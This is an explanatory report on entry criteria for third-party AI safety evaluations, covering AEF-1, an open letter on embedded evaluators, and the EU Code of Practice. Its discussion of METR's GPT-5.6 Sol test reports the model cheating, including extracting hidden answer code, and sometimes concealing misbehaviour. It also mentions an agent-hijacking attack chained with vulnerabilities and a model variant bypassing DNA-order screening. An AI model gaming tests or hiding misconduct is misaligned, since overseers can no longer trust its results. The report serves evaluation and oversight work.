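# How a common standard decides which AI safety evaluations to accept

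## What a shared regime accepts, and on what grounds

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something that could cause serious harm. In the simplest kind, an evaluator sends the model a list of questions or tasks, collects the answers and grades them, often using another model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, wrote before February 2025, describes three kinds that take more work. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and works through a long task, such as finding a hidden item in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand. Uplift studies check whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

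Developers, the companies that train the models, use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it. Safeguards are technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help, for instance by making the model refuse. On release, developers often publish a model report, or system card, with some of their test results. It can be hard to tell from the report how they reached those results, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* by the American broadcaster NPR. The evaluators NPR interviewed in September 2026 did not think their science could yet guarantee how a model will behave in use. The AI Security Institute had earlier judged the field too young to certify any system as safe. An evaluation is therefore evidence for a particular claim about a model, and good evidence for one claim can be nearly worthless for another.

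### Why developers' own tests are not enough

A company that wants to sell a model has reason to want a reassuring result, and it also designs the test. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told a 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Hiring an outside evaluator removes only part of the problem. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the developer still largely controls what the evaluator assesses, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. The developer may also decide whether to hire one at all. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework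 promised third-party evaluation only where the company itself judged that a release needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and says that safety claims for AI systems rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes also test models before release, but those institutes still depend on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models.

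A developer's own tests still have value. Its staff usually know the model best, and the AI Security Institute wants to see their internal results so that it can calibrate its own. Kalkar and colleagues accept that internal testing can be enough where the risk in use is low. But a reader who has only the developer's result can't tell how carefully the test was done.

Published results are also hard to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second measurement to check it against. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than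 the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported, the developers had filled in 0.0% of the reproducibility fields and the outsiders 16.6%. These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, not only safety tests, and they measure what people wrote down, which may be less than what they did. Even so, they explain most of the demand for common rules.

A body that collects safety evidence from several developers under such rules is, for short, a regime, and its conditions for accepting a piece of evidence are its entry criteria. Regimes differ in kind:

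- A shared benchmark gives every model the same tasks and the same scoring rule.
- A reporting standard leaves the choice of test to the evaluator and lays down what the write-up should contain; *Evaluation Cards* is a permissive one, in which a half-filled record still counts.
- A legal duty obliges developers to produce the evidence, as Illinois will from 2028, when its law SB 315 requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits concerning catastrophic risk.
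- A voluntary pledge binds only the companies that sign it, such as the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit to support outside testing, which Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe, or the White House accord of September 2026.

Some regimes mix the kinds. The European Union's Code of Practice, for example, spells out the details of a duty that the AI Act imposes. The kind matters because it determines the consequences of a rejection. A developer loses an entry in a results table if a benchmark rejects its score, but may be breaking the law if its audit fails to satisfy a statute.

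### Evaluator, test and report

A regime can accept one part of a submission while rejecting another. The first part is the evaluator, which covers who did the work, how competent they are, and what ties they have to the developer. The second is the test, which covers the tasks, the version of the model, the access given, and the time allowed. The third is the report, which contains what the evaluator wrote down and the developer allowed to be released.

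NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, ended up with four business days, and disclosed all of this. A regime might well trust SecureBio and consider its disclosure candid, but still doubt that four days were enough to find out what the model could do in biology.

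*Audit Cards* (2025), a template based on a survey of 28 earlier works, lists six kinds of context to report about an evaluation. The auditor's identity concerns the evaluator, while scope, methodology and access to resources concern the test. Process integrity and review mechanisms are harder to classify, because a developer's right to edit a draft limits the evaluator's freedom and also affects the report.

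Three words recur in arguments about entry criteria, and people use all of them loosely.

*Comparability* means that a difference between two results reflects a difference between the models, not between the ways they were tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members, most of them national governments, published guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It recommends always keeping the scoring constant, but letting prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find the most each model can do.

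*Independence* means that the developer cannot stop the evaluator from choosing a method or reporting an unwelcome finding, or punish it for doing so. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes this as freedom from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

*Verifiability* means that someone who took no part in the test can check the reported result against evidence. An average score alone is not enough for this, so the International Network wants evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version and all settings.

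An evaluation can have any of these without the others. If a developer runs a public benchmark on its own model and releases every log, the result is comparable and verifiable but not independent. A university group with no ties to any developer may publish a single figure that nobody can check.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regime that sorts evidence will make two kinds of mistakes. *False admission* is accepting evidence that does not support the safety claim made with it. *False exclusion* is rejecting evidence from which the regime would have learned something true and useful. The International Network's guidance offers a parallel in software that screens job applicants. An employer may care more about not missing strong candidates or more about keeping out weak ones, and has to say which before anyone can judge whether the software works.

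Stricter criteria usually reduce false admissions but increase false exclusions. A regime can reduce both errors at once only by learning more about each submission, which takes time and requires the developer's cooperation. Whether an admission is false also depends on the developer's claim, since the same test result may support a modest claim but not a bold one. Reviewers therefore can't tell which error they are making unless they consider what the developer wants to prove with the evidence.

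### An invented submission

The following case is invented, though nothing in it is far-fetched.

> A developer pays an outside evaluator a fixed fee to test whether a new model helps with biological weapons. The evaluator gets ten working days of query access to a near-final version of the model, with its safeguards on. It asks 200 questions, once each, and gets 4 harmful answers. Two of the evaluator's staff left the developer 14 months earlier. The developer may request redactions. A two-page summary is published.

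The evaluator is external in that it is not the developer, but many writers would not call it a third party. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, separates in-house testing (first-party) from contracted testing (second-party) and reserves "third-party" for independent work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws the line in much the same place, at commercial and contractual entanglement. Under these definitions, the fee alone means the evaluator is not a third party. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside a developer, focuses instead on how the fee works. It rules out payment that depends on the findings, a condition this evaluator's fixed fee meets. A fixed fee does not prevent an evaluator from depending on future contracts, however. Koivula and Tlaie worry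 about assessors who come to rely on regular work from a single company, and the submission does not state whether this evaluator hopes to be hired again.

Whether the two former employees have a conflict of interest depends on the rule. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions from the same forum, for covering only evaluation staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor *at the time of the evaluation*. He notes that the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. After fourteen months, the employees' past work would count under the PNAS rule but not under AEF-1.

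A larger weakness is that the test was run with the model's safeguards on. Query access only lets the evaluator send questions and read answers, so if the model refuses, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the dangerous knowledge or is withholding it. This is why the AI Security Institute asks for a version of the model without the safety training, as well as the one due for release. The 4 harmful answers in 200 are some evidence of how well the safeguards held against these questions, but very little evidence of what a person could get out of the model after finding a way around them.

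Asking each question only once is also a weakness, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. The International Network recommends several trials per question for this reason. If a question draws a harmful answer one time in ten, a single trial will miss the problem 90% of the time. A real attacker can ask ten times, and would then get at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The headline rate of 2% is also imprecise. Even if the 200 questions were a random sample of all the questions that matter, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8% to 5%.

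According to the summary, the evaluator tested a "near-final" version of the model. Kalkar and colleagues would tie any finding to the exact version tested and have somebody review the finding when the model changes. How much this matters here depends on what the developer changed in the last weeks before release, and a reader of the summary may have no way of knowing that.

The two-page report has room for the result and a description of the method, but not for the questions, the answers or the grading. Some of that should stay private, since people could misuse a list of questions that got past the safeguards. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the Canadian government's site, asks evaluators to state at least why they built the evaluation, which risks it tests for and in what contexts the results hold. Two pages are enough for that. The redactions are harder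 to judge. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow them for a limited time and to protect specific interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets. The invented developer may ask for cuts, but the submission doesn't specify on what grounds or whether the evaluator can refuse.

Both errors are easy to make here. If the developer cites the result to show that its model cannot help with biological weapons, and the regime accepts it as evidence for that claim, that is a false admission. If the regime rejects the whole result because of the fee, the former employees or the thin summary, that is a false exclusion. It would lose the finding that, shortly before release and with the safeguards running, the model gave harmful answers to four plain questions. Excluding this evidence would be awkward because it was unfavorable to the model.

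A regime can handle such a submission in four main ways. It can set **fixed minimum conditions** and reject anything that misses one of them, which is the approach behind AEF-1. It can allow **flexible entry**, taking in a wide range of evidence and asking whether each piece suits its purpose. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, leans towards this approach when it describes "fit-for-purpose" assessments that may confirm a claim, add an independent method or supply expertise that the developer lacks. A regime can also accept the submission at a **graded level**, with a label showing how much scrutiny it has received. Or it can leave the choice of evaluator to **qualification by a public body**. California has begun to do this with a law under which a state agency designates verification organisations, and the European Commission is exploring a system for scoring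 evaluators on competence and independence.

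## The case for fixed minimum conditions

The argument for a fixed minimum, or floor, starts with the developer's bargaining power. The developer has the model, so outsiders can test it before release only on terms the developer accepts. NPR reported that without a uniform set of rules, evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic".

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement for its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on the evaluation before publication. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even so, METR (2026) warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public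 information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR says OpenAI behaved well, but the contract didn't require it to. Another company might use the same clause to suppress a finding, and an evaluator who alone objects to the clause risks losing the work to one who will sign. If every evaluator refuses the clause, or if the standard excludes reports written under it, the developer gains nothing by switching evaluators. This is probably the best argument for fixed minimum conditions, and it doesn't depend on assuming bad faith.

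Fixed minimum conditions would also make "independent" a specific claim that someone could show to be false. In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Weeks later, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* still listed funding, access and reporting lines as open questions. A company could keep the pledge with an arrangement like METR's in June, or with a much weaker one, and call either independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

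### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, founded the Forum and chairs it. According to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the Forum has twelve member organisations. SecureBio, a biology evaluator that helped write AEF-1, has published how it meets each part of the standard, and Bak-Coleman quotes the clauses in order to criticise them.

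The condition on control is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This rules out a test by a subsidiary, but it does not rule out all payment. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes nothing from others, and never accepts money that depends on the results. METR is stricter. It is funded by donations and takes no funding from the leading AI companies or donations from their employees, although it does use a significant amount of free model time that the companies provide. Both arrangements seem to satisfy the condition.

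SecureBio treats control over the work separately and calls it analytic autonomy. It chooses its own methods, and when it writes a public report, it controls the analysis and the wording. The developer sees the report before publication so that it can point out confidential business information.

To meet the standard's requirement on access and resources, SecureBio requests a version of the model as close as possible to the one users will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received. If its access was too limited to judge some aspect of the model, it must say so publicly. An evaluator can therefore meet this requirement, at least as SecureBio applies it, either by getting enough access or by publicly disclosing that it didn't.

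The resulting reports are quite specific. SecureBio reported that it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and that OpenAI had switched off the biological content filters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both a likely launch version and a "railfree" variant, presumably one without the safeguards. The railfree variant found a way past some of the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient for a real attacker. The evaluators might have missed this if they had tested only the launch version.

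The transparency condition covers methods as well as results. SecureBio lists the evaluations it ran, the tools and settings it used, the scores, and how much time it had. It doesn't have to print the questions. It withholds protected intellectual property and material that could help someone do harm, but a developer can't remove a result for being unflattering. SecureBio also says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions, which takes only a sentence and is very useful to a reader who can't see the missing passage.

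AEF-1 mostly handles conflicts of interest through disclosure, requiring that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Its checklist breaks this requirement into questions, including one about current employment that Bak-Coleman finds too narrow. METR answered "No" to that question in a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, while one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's own policy has a broader test, in which staff write out the conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have materially less trust in the assessment. Job talks might well fail that test, but the people who have the conflict must make that judgment themselves, whereas anyone can check whether a person currently works for a company. A minimum standard that many evaluators apply to themselves needs factual questions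 like the one about employment, so it will miss some conflicts.

The evaluator publishes the completed checklist with its report, as METR did with its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. A regime can read a checklist in a few minutes and compare it with others. The evaluator answers the questions itself, so a dishonest one can lie, but a false answer to a written question is easier to expose than a vague assurance of independence.

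METR's assessment of Anthropic also shows how much an evaluator can leave out while keeping its independence. METR spent about 11 weeks working with internal data supplied by Anthropic and interviewed employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, but that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. If that is right,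 the redactions resemble the ones SecureBio allows.

The Forum names three early adopters: SecureBio, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce's evaluation of how chatbots respond to users in mental distress. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations for its evaluation. One standard can cover subjects as different as biology, loss of control and mental health because it sets the terms of the work, not the content of the test. The adopters are not an independent sample, however, since SecureBio and Transluce both belong to the Forum.

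### The open letter on embedded evaluators

AEF-1 suits an evaluator who receives a model for a week or two and writes a report. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies proposed the more ambitious step of embedding evaluators inside the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum replied with its open letter on 18 September. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from good terms. One of them is the chief executive of Transluce, which OpenAI later chose as one of its assessors.

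The letter gives five conditions and little argument for them, but the abuse each one is meant to prevent is fairly clear.

1. The evaluator must be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. The developer may not own or govern it, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. Otherwise a company could influence a report through a larger contract that has nothing to do with the evaluation.
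2. Developers should embed several organisations, with different expertise and across different risks, and let them state where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. A developer that needs only one evaluator can pick the most sympathetic.
3. Methods, findings, access and the terms of the work should be public, with narrow non-disclosure agreements and time-limited redactions for a short list of reasons. Evaluators should also be able to reach the company's board directly. This is aimed at findings that never come out, and at findings that reach the directors only after managers have softened them.
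4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unwelcome result. An evaluator who expects to lose next year's income over a finding has a reason not to look for it.
5. Access should match that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including systems, data, premises and private conversations with staff. There are exceptions for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data. With less than this, the company decides what the evaluator sees and the visit becomes a guided tour.

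Most of these conditions are duties of the developer, because an evaluator can refuse a bonus on its own but can't embed a second organisation or grant itself office space at the developer. The fifth condition is also stricter than SecureBio's practice under AEF-1, because an evaluator with poor access can't satisfy it by disclosing that its access was poor. The Forum cites AEF-1 as one example of conditions that others should standardise and enforce, and calls its own list incomplete.

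The letter's fourth condition protects evaluators, and its fifth promises them candid conversations with employees, but the letter contains no explicit protection for those employees. This gap became visible within weeks. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC. One of the two also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators would learn less at a company where employees are afraid to speak, even if they had every formal right of access.

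The letter can at least be used to judge real contracts. When OpenAI signed its first four embedded assessors in November, its terms with one of them, Apollo Research, allowed redactions of confidential information but not of findings merely because they were unfavourable, which is close to the third condition. The access fell short of the fifth condition because, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors were to get only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use.

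### Freedom from interference and the quality of a test

An evaluation could meet every condition in AEF-1 and still be a bad test. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is relevant here too, because the measurement went wrong for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's lawyers.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model repeatedly cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, METR's usual method, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

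The tasks could not cope with a model that attacked the test, and no rule about control or conflicts would have fixed that. Lack of access was not the problem either, since METR had the final model, a railfree version and the model's raw written reasoning. METR was, however, free to publish all three numbers and disown them. A developer that controlled the text could have published only the 11.3 hours, the most reassuring of the three. So the conditions help with quality indirectly, by letting a competent evaluator admit that a test has failed.

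Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in a working paper for the research organisation RAND, name four qualities of a good evaluation. Internal validity is roughly whether the test measures what it claims to. External validity is whether the result holds outside the test, reproducibility is whether a repeat gives the same result, and portability is whether others can run the test elsewhere. AEF-1's access rules bear on internal validity, since refusals to answer hide a model's capabilities. Its disclosure rules help others repeat the work. The standard barely addresses external validity, which may be the hardest of the four. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

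SecureBio evidently sees the gap, because it adds its own rules. It keeps one set of tasks private and compares the model's scores on these with its scores on the other tasks. A large difference suggests that the model was exposed to the other tasks before. SecureBio also puts "canary strings", which are unusual sequences of characters, into its files to make leaks easy to trace. It gives developers summary scores so that they can't train towards particular questions, and it publishes corrections when it finds errors. SecureBio lists all of these measures as additional to AEF-1, so an evaluator could presumably complete the AEF-1 checklist honestly even if the model had memorised the test questions.

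Meeting the conditions is evidence that nobody interfered with the test, and it gives readers some of what they need to judge the test themselves. That is a good reason to require the conditions, provided that the regime doesn't present a pass as a mark of quality. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, is similarly modest about its rules for embedded work. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the rules as a minimal starting point and warns that embedding may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

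A harder problem for fixed minimum conditions is that a test can fail one and still be informative. If METR had been embedded, its June evaluation would have failed the letter's third condition, because OpenAI had the right to block certain conclusions. Yet the post reported that the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and that it had sometimes concealed misbehaviour. A standard that applied the letter's conditions to every outside evaluation would have excluded those findings.

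### The invented submission

The biological weapons test from the previous section does better against AEF-1 than its sparse summary might suggest. The table is based on the standard's wording where Bak-Coleman quotes it, and on SecureBio's practice elsewhere.

| Condition | What the submission shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A fixed fee, and no sign that the developer owns or runs the evaluator | Met |
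| Autonomy | Nothing on who chose the questions or had the last word on the text | Unknown |
| Access and resources | Ten working days of queries to a near-final model, with safeguards on | Met only if the report admits the limits |
| Transparency | Two pages, enough for the settings, the model version and the dates | Met if those details are there |
| Redaction | The developer may request cuts, on unstated grounds | Unknown |
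| Conflicts | Two former employees, who left 14 months ago | The employment question doesn't catch them |
| Checklist | None mentioned | Missing |

A strict regime would reject this submission, but most of its problems are easy to fix. The evaluator could complete the checklist in an afternoon, mention the former employees, add a sentence on the limits of testing with the safeguards on, and ask the developer to confirm in writing that it can't cut a finding for being unfavourable. The conditions don't set a number of trials, so the submission would then probably pass while still relying on 200 questions asked once each.

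The letter's conditions would fit poorly because this evaluator was never embedded. If the regime applied them anyway, the submission would fail on access alone, however much more the evaluator disclosed.

Rejecting the evidence could also help the developer. The evaluator can't force the company to give up its influence over redactions, so a developer that disliked the four harmful answers could refuse to give it up and let the regime reject the evidence. To prevent this, the regime would have to either publish each rejection, naming the condition that failed and the party responsible, or accept the four answers as evidence and state the doubts about them.

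## The case for flexible entry

Fixed minimum conditions work only if somebody knows in advance which features of an evaluation matter. Supporters of flexible entry doubt that anybody does yet. They would first establish what a piece of evidence is supposed to show, then whether the evaluator's access and method could have shown it. Developers are prominent among these supporters and would gain from looser rules, but several of their reasons are still sound.

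### Why one rule may not fit

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, presents the developers' side. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) The submission argues that the science of evaluation is young, that few outsiders can assess a model's gravest risks, and that nobody has yet established how to tell a valid external test from an invalid one. Regulators who fix the qualifications now would therefore be guessing, and a bad guess would exclude useful people. The submission objects in particular to naming a PhD as a qualification for evaluation staff. This objection is reasonable, since someone who has spent ten years breaking into corporate networks may judge a model's hacking ability better than someone with a doctorate.

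Tests also go out of date. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them the way a user would. A standard written then might well have fixed the prompts and the grading of answers, which would be little help in evaluating an agent that works for hours using software tools. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, describe this as a classic dilemma for regulators, because very specific rules are obsolete before they take effect and vague ones leave companies unsure what is required.

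Qualified evaluators are also scarce. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and few people have both deep knowledge of a subject and skill at drawing out a model's abilities. Strict criteria would shrink the pool further, at least at first. Over a few years they might enlarge it, because a firm requirement gives new evaluators a reason to set up. The shortage therefore supports a transition period more than it supports permanently loose rules.

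The security argument is harder to dismiss. Evaluators need a version of the model without safety training to measure what it knows, and a leak of that version could be very dangerous. The Forum wants evaluators to show that they can protect such access before they get it, and then to receive only the minimum information necessary. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum proposes nearly the opposite, with evaluators getting access like a senior employee's. If every external check required that much access, a developer would have to either expose its most sensitive systems to people examining a minor claim or commission fewer checks. But under a "minimum necessary" rule, the developer usually decides what is necessary, and an evaluator can't easily argue for documents whose contents it doesn't know.

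A rigid rule can also reward form over substance if it relies on a proxy, which a company can satisfy without doing what the rule was for. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) aims to avoid unnecessary proxies for this reason. Good evaluators also often find problems by going beyond the plan. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) probed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team found two vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. On further analysis, it combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent itself. The combination worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

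A team following a checklist might have stopped at the first, reassuring conclusion. This account comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), and companies choose which collaborations to write about, so we can't infer from it how often informal arrangements turn out this well. But it shows that a voluntary, custom arrangement can produce a finding that embarrasses the developer.

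### Three jobs for an outside evaluator

The best argument for flexible entry is implicit in the Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessment. The report separates three jobs an outside evaluator can do, and conditions that are essential for one job would be pointless or harmful for another.

In **confirmation**, the evaluator checks the developer's own work. One way is to rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, usually only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. A rerun requires a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, which the Forum admits is often difficult to achieve. It can expose a mistake in the original test or show that the score depends on trivial wording.

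The evaluator can also review the method without running anything. A reviewer might ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or just a good knowledge of microbiology. This kind of review takes expertise and the full test design, and works best early, while the developer can still change the design. It won't catch errors in running the test. The evaluator can also read the developer's whole argument, from results to release decision, and look for bad reasoning, such as treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. But the documents describe the system the developer meant to build, which may differ from the one it runs.

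**Robustness** work tests the same safety claim by a different method. In an open-ended assessment, the evaluator picks the method. The Forum thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough, though a version with less safety training could also be provided. In adversarial testing, the evaluator attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would, so the safeguards have to be on. With a list of known weaknesses, the evaluator doesn't have to find them again. If several evaluators reach the same conclusion using different methods, that conclusion deserves more trust, though the Forum warns that outside methods vary in quality.

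**Supplementation** means that outside experts help the developer with its own tests. A biologist might design questions that the company's staff couldn't write, or a security firm might lend people during a busy period. It mainly requires rare expertise and a good working relationship with the internal team. The Forum describes it as less about evaluating safety claims than about extending what the developer can do, so a regime shouldn't count even eminent experts' help as an external check.

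Some of the fixed conditions from the previous section seem too general for these jobs. When SecureBio applies AEF-1, it insists on choosing its own methods, but an evaluator replicating a developer's test has to use the developer's method. A version of the model without safeguards is very useful for measuring the model's knowledge, but it can't show whether the safeguards work and isn't needed for reviewing documents. The writers of a fixed standard could add an exception for each case, but the standard would then be mostly flexible.

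The Forum is much less convincing on who decides which job a model needs. It has developers choose when to bring in evaluators and how deep the evaluation should go, based on what the developers expect to be most informative, and it hedges almost every recommendation with "may" or "where appropriate". It suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous capability, while a model near or past a threshold might also need robustness work. That is reasonable, but the developer's own tests normally establish how near the model is. The Forum also lets a developer's own staff carry out open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the teams behind the original tests. This may be good practice inside a company, but a regime that accepted the result as third-party evidence would have given up the distinction between developer and evaluator.

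### Stating the claim first

Nobody can judge whether evidence suits its purpose until the developer states that purpose. OpenAI offered a way to do this on 22 September 2026, when it published its priorities and principles for third-party assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts, wrote them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports two definitions that the rest of the document depends on.

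A *safety claim* is a statement about a model's safety that is precise enough to test against evidence. The developer should state which risks and circumstances the claim covers, what assumptions it rests on and when it no longer holds. In a *safety case*, the developer combines several claims into a structured argument that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and acknowledges what is still uncertain or dangerous.

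By this definition, "our model is safe for biology" is not a safety claim, because it names no conditions and no result would clearly refute it. A much better claim would be "With its safeguards on, the model gives harmful help in response to fewer than one in a thousand plain requests." An evaluator could try to disprove it, and a regime could tell which kind of test was relevant.

OpenAI names four areas for assessment. Evaluators would review the safety cases for training, evaluation, and internal and external use of the model. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether the team kept to its own conditions, and whether the training methods reward a model for deception, gaming its score, or getting around restrictions. OpenAI expects several evaluators to divide this work according to their expertise.

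For safeguards, OpenAI wants evaluators to have "grey box" access, which in security testing usually means partial knowledge of a system's inner workings. Evaluators would test whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and whether they stop the model from making people more capable of cyber or biological attacks. OpenAI also wants authorised tests under realistic operating conditions, including tests of how agents interact with access controls and with the sandboxes meant to contain them.

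Seven principles cover how the work should run. Constantin reports that developers would get time to fix findings before publication and could request redactions. Time for fixes makes sense when an evaluator has found a way around the safeguards, because early publication would reveal it to attackers. There is less reason to wait when the evaluator has found that a safety case is badly argued, since attackers gain little from knowing that. If the report has to wait for a repair, the public may learn of the flaw only after the model is on sale. A regime could accept a delay where the evaluator agrees that publication would help attackers, set a maximum length for it, and require the report to describe the problem as the evaluator first found it.

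OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also lists what OpenAI thinks reports need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and harness (the software around the model during the test), the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks made on the results. A regime could strictly enforce these disclosures and the rule that developers state their claims, while giving developers latitude over methods. This seems to be the most defensible form of flexible entry. It takes more work to run than a checklist, because somebody competent has to read each report and decide whether it bears on the claim.

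### Flexibility inside a legal duty

The European Union has built flexibility into rules with legal force, whereas developers can ignore a trade association's report. The AI Act requires the companies behind the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", large-scale harms specific to those models. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they complied in other ways (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on external evaluation.

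Those rules are in Appendix 3.5 of the final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). They first require the developer to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for the systemic risk in question, in addition to running its own tests. The Code names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it has to see.

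These qualifications don't include a degree. They also don't cover fees or former jobs, so those have to be addressed under the term "independent", and the EU's AI Office is exploring how to score independence. The developer must provide adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and the model's outputs without permission, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions.

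#### The "similarly safe" exemption

A developer can skip the external evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, in which case the AI Office must also have received the report. The developer must know the reference model well, and the Code treats this as met if the developer built it. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

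The developer then compares the new model with the reference model on three points:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in ability that add no material risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

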